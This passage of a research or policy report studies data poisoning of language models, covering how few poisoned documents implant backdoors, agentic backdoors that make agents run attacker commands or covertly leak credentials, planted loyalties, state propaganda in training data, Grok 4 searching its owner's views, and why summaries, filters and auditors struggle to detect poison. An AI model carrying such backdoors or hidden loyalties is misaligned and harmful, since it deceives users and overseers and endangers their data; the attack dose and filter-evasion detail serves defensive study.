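Count also dominated in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

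S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well. Their best fit for the Pythia runs did not include dataset size.

The researchers got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the switch to German to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

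The threshold depends on the training settings. When the researchers reduced the step size (η in the weight-update formula) to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents also comes from testing one behaviour under one set of conditions. Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but nothing in between, so they didn't find the exact threshold even for that case.

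### Why count mattered more than share

This is probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on more of them neither reinforces nor contradicts what the model has learned to do when the trigger appears. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any dilution.

Share does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

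Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The difference from backdoors makes sense, because every clean document helps a model predict ordinary text and so counteracts this kind of damage. The poisoned share also seems to matter for some covert data that looks harmless to a reader.

Training algorithms average the gradients over a batch of documents, then update the weights once. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that include poison, and that several poisoned examples in the same step are partly wasted. They leave this for further investigation.

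In a large, well-shuffled dataset, the number of training steps that include poisoned data is nearly equal to the number of poisoned documents. If a developer split the example corpus into batches of 10,000 documents, there would be 1.5 million batches, and the chance that any two of 250 poisoned documents landed in the same batch would be about 2%.

### The share of poison in the example corpus

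If 420,000 tokens were also enough for a model trained on the example corpus, the poisoned share would be

420,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000028%

or about 0.000003%. That is one token in 36 million. Counted in documents, it is 250 among 15 billion, or one in 60 million.

This extrapolates far beyond the sizes Souly and colleagues tested. The example corpus is 58 times as large as their largest dataset, and at 20 tokens per parameter it would suit a model with 750 billion parameters. A developer might instead train a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus, at more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, but the experiments never went above 40. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. The trend was steady across a twentyfold range, so a moderately larger model would probably behave the same way, but there is less reason for confidence at 58 times the data.

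It is also unclear whether the amount of poisoned data should be measured in documents or tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could get one web page into a dataset could make the page longer, which suggests that tokens matter. The conjecture about gradient steps suggests that the number of separate updates matters more. Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents but not their typical length, so their main experiments can't distinguish the two.

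An outsider also has to plant many more documents than the attack needs, because most will never reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text posted as comments on public web pages. They used archived pages rather than live websites, and filters from an open data pipeline. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, while an insider would need to add only the 250. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many pages.

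### How long a backdoor lasts

A model keeps training long after it reads a poisoned document. Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor faded slowly. In one run, it weakened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. How quickly it faded also depended on how the poison had been spread across batches, even among models that had all reached nearly 100% success. Because they had only three such mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

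Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, some models switched to German even when given a phrase that resembled the trigger. These misfires soon became rare, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A tester would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Training directly against the unwanted behaviour removes it much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. These examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained the models not to answer in German, which was the behaviour the attacker wanted. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples were enough to cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. A developer who didn't know which behaviour to look for might not have equivalent data.

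The researchers didn't put their 72 gibberish models through realistic post-training, and they say it remains an open question whether such backdoors would persist. Other evidence is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. The strongest evidence that backdoors can persist comes from a study of AI agents.

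### Backdoors in AI agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

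Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing the name of an AI company, which could turn up naturally on that company's computers. After all three stages, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. The success rates for single attempts were 51% with the file path and 2% with the rare string.

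This shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive full clean post-training, at least in small models and with a poisoned share of 0.1%. Preference training, which deactivated the backdoor in the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments, made almost no difference here. Hu and colleagues suggest that their clean data taught the agent how to use commands without correcting what it had already learned about the trigger.

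The dose, however, was far larger than in the gibberish experiments. A share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, mostly with one run each. The table gives the results for the rare string, again counting one success in 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
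| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 (average of three runs) | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three sizes. These documents were much shorter than the 250 that Souly and colleagues succeeded with, at about 200 tokens each, so the two results are not directly comparable. The test with 2,500 documents is a closer comparison. It used about 500,000 tokens of poison, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, and had almost no effect on the agents.

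The results in the table are also noisy. The attack on the middle model succeeded more often with 50,000 poisoned documents than with 500,000, even though the poison also made up a smaller share of its data. Even at the highest dose, three runs of that model with the file-path trigger gave success rates from 24% to 84%. Success also depended on the content of the poison. At the same share of poison, the largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.7% with one style of document and 3.2% with another. So no single number of documents can serve as a safe limit.

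For fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer threshold in *SilentCall*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker once the system date reached a certain year, without mentioning this in its replies. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was about ten times that for the switch to German in GPT-3.5-turbo. The more complex behaviour may not explain the whole gap, because the models and training methods also differed.

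Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss was almost identical across the four runs, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the difference.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models also leaked credentials without the trigger. Of the 27 such models in which the backdoor took hold, only 7 kept these leaks to 2% or less, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous. An insider at a large developer could easily keep poisoned examples in the minority. 1,000 poisoned examples would be about 0.05% of the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples listed in *Alignment Pretraining*.

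### From fixed triggers to loyalties

Every behaviour described so far is narrow, and a broad secret loyalty would require much more of the model. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the 72-model study as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful ones.

More complicated conditions seem to need more data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. With nine strings, some runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples, and with ten, most had not. A loyalty that depends on context may be even harder to implant. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed a file of about 60,000 conversations to implant one, whereas a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples.

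Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to implant something closer to a loyalty. The poison praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the resulting preference needed no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

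In the largest model, a poisoned share of 0.001% raised the score from 52.5% to 63.7%. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so about 520,000 of them were poisoned, close to the amount that produced gibberish in the 72-model study. A hundred times as much poison raised the score only to 71.5%. A small amount of text can therefore shift a model's preferences, though a shift of 11 percentage points is a much weaker effect than a backdoor that works almost every time.

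Fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour then removed most of the tilt. Afterwards, the same model scored only 2 to 3 points above an unpoisoned one, whatever the dose. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, with the smallest retaining about 40% of it and the two largest less than 15%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with success rising from 13% to 52% to 93% as model size increased. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model expresses opinions in general, which would weaken a preference or loyalty that is always active but leave one that depends on a rare trigger intact. Neither study shows what would happen in today's largest models, since both used models smaller than the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

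It is therefore very uncertain how much pretraining data a behaviour as demanding as Hu and colleagues' backdoor would need at full scale. They mainly used about 100 million tokens to implant it. If the absolute number of tokens matters, the same amount might be enough in the example corpus, where it would make up 0.0007% of the text. If the share of the dataset matters, the attacker would need 15 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens in their main runs, so they could not tell which matters.

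## What could a published summary show about poisoned data?

A training-content summary contains none of the data itself, so a reader checking for poisoning can only look for a source that seems out of place. For the four attacks below, we assume that the developer fills in every field completely and honestly, which the largest companies have not yet done.

### Four attacks and the entries they would leave

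Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned pages, enough for a simple backdoor in experiments, on a small website. If the developer collected them with its own crawler, the site would appear in the EU summary only if it ranked among the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Whether 250 pages are enough for that depends on how many domains the developer crawled. A few websites are huge and most are tiny, so assume that the site at rank r supplies an amount of text proportional to 1/r, a pattern called Zipf's law. If the whole example corpus came from N domains, the number of documents from the site at rank r would be

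d(r) = 15,000,000,000 / (r · H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

With a million domains, H is about 14.4, and the last site on the list, at rank 100,000, would supply about 10,400 documents, so the attacker's site would be missing. With 100 million domains, H is about 19, and the last site on the list, at rank 10 million, would supply only about 80 documents. The attacker's site would be on the list, along with nearly ten million others, most of which no reader would recognise.

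If the developer took the pages from Common Crawl instead, the summary would contain only the archive's name. That is still of some use, because anyone can search the archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes one such audit, which found pages from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. But a reader has to know which site to look for, and the developer's filters may have removed pages that are in the archive.

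An attacker can also alter text on a large site that readers expect to see on the list. In the DeepSeek R1 case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the malicious text was in public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The EU template asks for domain names in the form "example.com", so a correct entry would be "github.com", which covers every repository on the site and which readers would expect for a model that writes code. A reader who already suspected a particular page could compare its edit history with the crawl dates, but OpenAI's crawling period for GPT-6 Astra is about 13 years long, so this would rule out very little.

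The third attack is a fine-tuning file written by an insider. In the summary, it belongs under other sources, or under synthetic data if the insider had a model write the examples. Google and OpenAI already mention data from their workforce or from human trainers, and such statements are true even if one of those people secretly works for someone else. The file wouldn't change the size band either, because even the 60,000 conversations that Lamerton and Roger used to implant a narrow loyalty would be a tiny addition to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

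In the last case, the developer trains on text from another model without knowing that someone has compromised that model. The EU summary is more useful here because the entry should link, where possible, to the other model's own summary, so a reader can trace the data back through several generations of models. The links stop at any model that was never on the market, although the European Commission sometimes asks for a general description of that model's training data. The field also excludes models that clean or enrich data, so a compromised model that decided which documents to keep could influence the whole dataset without being listed.

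| Attack | Where the source would appear in the EU summary | Where it would appear under AB 2013 | Would anything look unusual? | What a reader could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 pages on a small website | Crawled data, if the site is in the top 10% of domains; or public datasets, under a name such as Common Crawl | Sources or owners, probably as public web data | No | Search the public dataset for a site they already suspect |
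| Altered text on a large site or code host | Crawled data, under the site's domain name | Sources or owners, probably as public web data | No, because developers commonly use such sites | Compare a suspected page's edit history with the crawling dates |
| Fine-tuning file written by an insider | Other sources, or synthetic data | Sources or owners, as the company's own data | No | Ask the company, or wait for an employee to come forward |
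| Synthetic data from a compromised model | Synthetic data, with the model's name if it is on the market | Synthetic data, as a yes or no | Not until someone discovers the compromise | Follow the link to the other model's summary, and look for more models trained on its output |

These entries look ordinary because the poison either makes up a very small part of a source or comes from a source that developers normally use. A summary can reveal more when the data favouring an actor is plentiful and comes from sites the actor is known to control.

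### State media in training data

State media are the best-studied example. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, compiled 1,183 web addresses of state media outlets and found 118 million articles from them in the public web datasets FineWeb and FineWeb-2. In English, state media made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. The share of those state-media pages that came from outlets whose editorial line the state controls, rather than from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked web crawlers while controlled outlets mostly stayed open.

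The shares are far higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since the 7.7% for Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from independent broadcasters.

If developers published the domain lists that the EU template calls for, anyone could run the same comparison on a commercial model. Russia's controlled outlets alone had 8.26 million English pages in FineWeb, so the larger ones would easily rank in the top 10% of domains. Readers would learn that the outlets were present, but not how much text they supplied, because the list needn't include amounts. The template also doesn't divide domains by language, so a reader might find a Uyghur news site on the list without learning that such sites supplied a sixth of the model's Uyghur training text.

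Domain names also don't reveal text that has spread to other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for the text itself. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

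Only 12% of the matching documents were on a known government or news domain. Someone who checked a complete list of domains against a register of state outlets would therefore miss most of this text.

Waight and colleagues measured the effect on answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random web pages. All three then went through standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers trained the model on these articles in a concentrated block, so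 the experiment doesn't show how many would be needed if they were scattered through trillions of tokens.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model without the state media and test it again. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on the six studies together.

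Governments wrote most of this text for human readers, and developers collected it because it was free, so it is not data poisoning as defined here. Waight and colleagues consider the mechanism similar to poisoning but think the influence so far has been unintentional.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The Pravda network is a more likely case of deliberate poisoning. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a model for European languages, puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024 and describes their main purpose as flooding training data. If all of these articles reached the example corpus, they would make up 0.024% of its documents, or about one in 4,200. There would be 14,400 times as many of them as the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments.

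Other operations may be harder to recognise from a list of domains because some of their sites could pass for reference works. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One plan was for about 200,000 web pages to influence search results and AI systems in Germany. Others involved fake think tanks and Wikipedia lookalikes, at least three of which went online before their hosting company blocked them.

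Estimates of how often chatbots repeat this propaganda vary widely. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the Pravda network's claims in about a third of answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a later study in which four chatbots answered 13 questions about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos found that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) puts the figure at about 70% for two models, and its questions were about topics that mainstream news had barely covered.

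The models in the GDI study found these claims by searching the web while answering. The EU summary excludes such retrieved text, so even a perfect summary would omit what may be the main way this kind of propaganda reaches models. But DFRLab found signs that models had also learned some of it in training.

A developer can also use a summary to report what it removed. TildeOpen's developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. They believed they were the first to do this. The EU template has a field for the removal of illegal content, where a developer could mention sanctioned sites, but it doesn't require developers to describe political filtering.

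Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying result of model tampering, because standard tests of a model's answers can detect it fairly easily. The summary is therefore most informative about a problem that testers could probably find without it, but it can still help explain what they find. For example, a tester who noticed that a model was more favorable to a government in one language than in another could check whether the summary lists that government's media outlets among the sources.

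### When someone later discovers a problem

If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a popular public dataset, they could search published summaries for its name and list the models to retest, without waiting for each company to investigate. The EU template also asks for links to earlier versions of each summary, so researchers could check whether a company had changed its entry after the news broke. They could also search for a hacked website in the domain lists or a compromised model in the synthetic data field.

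This works only if the entry is specific enough. Because OpenAI doesn't say which versions of Common Crawl it used, a warning about one version would leave it unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on that version. A developer may also have used only part of a dataset, and a general description of how it chose that part may not show whether the poisoned documents were included.

The 3% cut-off for naming public datasets is a bigger obstacle. For the example corpus, that could be 300 billion tokens, more than six times all the post-training data in the Olmo 3 recipe. A public fine-tuning dataset would almost never be large enough that the developer had to name it, although a poisoned one could affect every model trained on it. Tracing also fails for private datasets whose names the developer may withhold.

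A summary is also a public, dated statement that someone can later prove false. For example, OpenAI said it did not train GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, and a leaked file or an employee's testimony could contradict this. Shen and colleagues think the push to check disclosures may have to come from consumers, data workers and vendors who know that the published information is wrong. A regulator with such evidence would have a fairly simple case, since it would only have to show that the company misdescribed its data, not that the data was harmful. Proving a summary true is much harder because no single document can confirm it.

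A model's outputs can sometimes contradict its developer's published summary. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly. Newer models had substantially higher rates on the same test. If a developer had declared that it removed all such text, this result would count against that claim. It wouldn't prove that the developer had crawled a particular outlet, since the same phrases appear on many other sites.

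Vague statements are much harder to disprove. No leaked file could contradict a company that wrote only that it "may" use certain models. The European think tank Open Future warns in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) that companies have ample incentive to disclose as little as possible, because openness can attract scrutiny. The risk of being proved wrong adds to that incentive unless the regulator also penalises vagueness.

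The threat of a penalty may not deter an insider, because the EU fines the company, and an employee working for a foreign government may not care about that. A junior insider wouldn't need to lie, because the colleague who prepares the summary would truthfully write that staff produced some of the examples. A senior insider could leave the poisoned file out of the summary and approve it, and the summary would look the same to readers.

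### Favouritism without planted data: Grok 4

A model can also favour someone even if nobody planted training data for that purpose. xAI gave this kind of explanation for why Grok 4, in July 2025, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Willison showed in his article *Grok* (2025) that the behaviour was easy to reproduce. He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw it search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

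The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, seemed the most likely cause. Willison got Grok to print its instructions and found no mention of Musk and a direction to look for sources representing all sides. The wording of the question greatly affected the response. When he asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of arguments. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views as a guide when a user asked for its own.

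xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The company added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it had also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". This suggests that xAI didn't see the prompt as the whole problem.

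If xAI's account is right, even a complete list of the training data would contain nothing suspicious. The model needed to know only who built it and who owned the company, and ordinary news coverage contains both facts. But a published summary would look equally ordinary if an employee had instead slipped in a few hundred examples of deferring to Musk. There was some reason to wonder about this, since The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) mentions Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he regards as "woke" orthodoxy in the technology industry. Willison's tests of the model's behaviour and reasoning support the innocent explanation, but the fields of a summary could not have settled the question.

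### Would finer lists help attackers?

Critics of the EU template want more detail. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the think tank Open Future recalls that it and Mozilla had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% of domains or 100,000 domains, with separate lists for text, images and video. The official version allows one combined ranking, in which text-heavy sites could crowd out the main sources of images. For this report's purposes, the weights would be the most valuable addition, especially if developers also divided them by language. A reader could then see, for example, that state outlets supplied a sixth of the Uyghur text.

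Attackers could also use a published list to choose targets. Listing large sites would help them little, because they can already guess that developers collect popular code hosts and reference works. The person who poisoned the repositories used for DeepSeek R1 and the operators of the Pravda network both worked without an official list of sources. A list that included small sites would be more useful to attackers, who could look for a site with weak security or buy the expired domain of an abandoned one.

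Details of filtering would probably help attackers more than domain names would. Banerjee and Aarne imagine foreign agents working out what kinds of text pass a company's filters, then flooding public repositories with it. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker who always passed the filters would succeed in about 2.4% of attempts (3.4% × 72%), so placing 250 comments would take about 10,000 attempts instead of roughly 190,000. Exact crawling schedules could also help, because an attacker could alter a page just before a crawl and restore it afterwards.

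This conflicts with another of Open Future's requests, for technical detail about filtering. Open Future wants that detail because a company could technically comply with the present rules by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Researchers who study bias have good reason to want more than that. But publishing exact filter rules seems risky enough that developers should give them to regulators in confidence instead.

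The case for publishing domain names is stronger for large sites than for small ones. Publishing the names and weights of large sources would make bulk propaganda visible and help with later tracing, while giving attackers little they couldn't guess. Listing every small site would help readers less, because they would have no reason to suspect an unfamiliar name until someone had found poison there.

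Instead of publishing a list of every site, a developer could answer questions about individual sites, as the European Commission recommends for copyright holders. But an attacker who owns a small website and wrote its pages is also a copyright holder, and a "yes" would confirm that the developer had used content from the site.

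## Could an auditor with the whole dataset find the poison?

Suppose a developer gives an auditor every document used in training, accurately described, and the auditor only has to judge whether any of the data is harmful. Suppose also that anyone who read a poisoned document would notice something wrong, such as a nonsense phrase followed by gibberish. The poison would still be very hard to find because pretraining datasets are so large.

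### Reading a random sample

The simplest audit is to read documents chosen at random. If a share p of the documents is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

With 250 poisoned documents in the example corpus, p is one in 60 million. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them, np, the average number in the sample, has to be about 3. The auditor would need to sample about 180 million documents, or 1.2% of the corpus. Reading each one for a minute would take one person 3 million hours, or about 1,500 working years.

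An auditor would learn almost nothing from a smaller sample. A random sample of a million documents would have a 1.7% chance of including a poisoned one. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that someone had planted the 250 documents, finding none of them in that sample should lower the estimate only to about 9.85%.

An auditor who has some idea where to look can sample fewer documents. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a particular 1% of the corpus, such as pages from recently registered domains, a sample of 1.8 million documents from that part would be enough. If the auditor guessed wrong, the sample would contain none of them.

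### False alarms

Software can check every document, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags a share t of the poisoned documents and a share f of the clean ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would flag 15 million clean documents in the example corpus and at most 250 poisoned ones. Even if it caught all 250, only one flag in 60,000 would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one clean document in 60 million.

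An error rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a poison filter for images with captions. Its developers also ran the filter on unpoisoned data, where it removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. Text filters may do better, but a pretraining corpus is also a mixture of sources. An error rate of 5% would mean 750 million false alarms.

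An auditor could run a second classifier on the flagged documents, and then a third. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 15 million to 15,000 and then to 15. But their errors would probably overlap a lot, because the web is full of spam, badly extracted text and encoded files, and all three could flag a page of such junk as gibberish poison.

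False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to clean the data, because deleting all 15 million flagged documents unread would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. Developers already tolerate larger losses from standard rule-based filters, which remove 18% of high-quality text according to a finding cited in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026). But an auditor who has to say whether anyone tampered with the data can't settle the question by deleting documents. Even for cleaning, Banerjee and Aarne note that many filters with strong detection rates become impractical at scale because they remove too much good data.

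### How much poison gets past a good filter

Deletion also leaves whatever the filter misses. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison an attacker would need in order to get enough past an imperfect filter. If a backdoor needs T₀ tokens of poison and the filter catches a share t of it, the attacker has to supply

T = T₀ / (1 − t)

They treat 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, as enough for a backdoor. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, which would make the total about 46% larger.

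| Share of poison caught | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens, at 1,150 per document | Tokens, at 1,680 per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,000 | 420,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million |

Banerjee and Aarne apply this to a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. Against a filter that catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of that dataset. If the filter catches 99%, the share falls to 0.000029%. They conclude that even extremely accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model.

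The calculation assumes that the filter never flags a clean document, which favours the defender. It also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, and that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues trained.

A good filter would also make poisoning much harder for outsiders. By the earlier estimate from Graf and colleagues, an outsider posting comments would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents past ordinary filters. A further filter that caught 99.9% of the poison would raise that to 190 million pages. So much poison would also be easier to find before the further filter ran. If 250,000 poisoned documents were among 15 billion, a random sample of 180,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor should therefore ask for the documents the developer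 filtered out as well as those it kept. None of this would stop an insider who adds documents after the filter has run.

In practice, attackers will write poison that the filter is likely to miss. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference they don't consider significant. The filters were designed to keep readable, good-quality English, and the planted comments were readable.

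Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from less natural poison, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the kind of planted claims that shift a model's beliefs.

A developer can estimate its filter's catch rate by planting known malicious samples and counting how many get through. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such canary tests as a way to notice that someone has sabotaged a filter. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of poison the testers thought of.

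### The cost of having a model read everything

Language models can read far more text than people can, and developers already use small ones to label whole corpora. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that labelled 23.6 billion web documents by topic, quality and other features. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 chips. Idahl and colleagues built a 4-billion-parameter model that answers 18 questions about each document, including whether it contains harmful content and how far commercial interests bias it. It takes 10.3 hours to label a million documents on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Their speed figures imply documents of roughly 1,000 tokens, as in the example corpus.

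For larger models, the prices companies charge give a rough guide to cost. Google Cloud charges $0.375 per million input tokens for bulk use of Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, under a promotion that runs until the end of December 2026. Its standard rate for the newer Gemini 4 Argon is $4 per million. The table scales these prices to the example corpus and to the 45 billion tokens of post-training data in the Olmo 3 recipe.

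| Reader | Example corpus (15 trillion tokens) | Post-training data (45 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion-parameter model | 57,000 GPU-hours | 170 GPU-hours |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 154,500 GPU-hours | 460 GPU-hours |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, input only | $5.6 million | $17,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, input only | $60 million | $180,000 |

The dollar figures leave out the cost of the model's answers. One-word answers would add little, but Google charges $20 per million tokens for Argon's output, so 200 tokens of reasoning about each document would add $60 million. More thorough analysis costs far more. *IdeaLens* (2026), a project that studies ideas in long documents, spent $66,428 using models to outline and otherwise process about a million of them. At that rate, the example corpus would cost about $1 billion.

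A cheaper method is to have a small model read everything and a stronger one reread what it flags. If the small model flagged 15 million documents, Argon could read them for about $60,000. A large developer could afford this, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. A model that reads one document at a time may be unable to tell a planted page of gibberish from an ordinary broken one, because the clue may be that 250 pages contain the same odd phrase.

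### Searching for a known phrase or name

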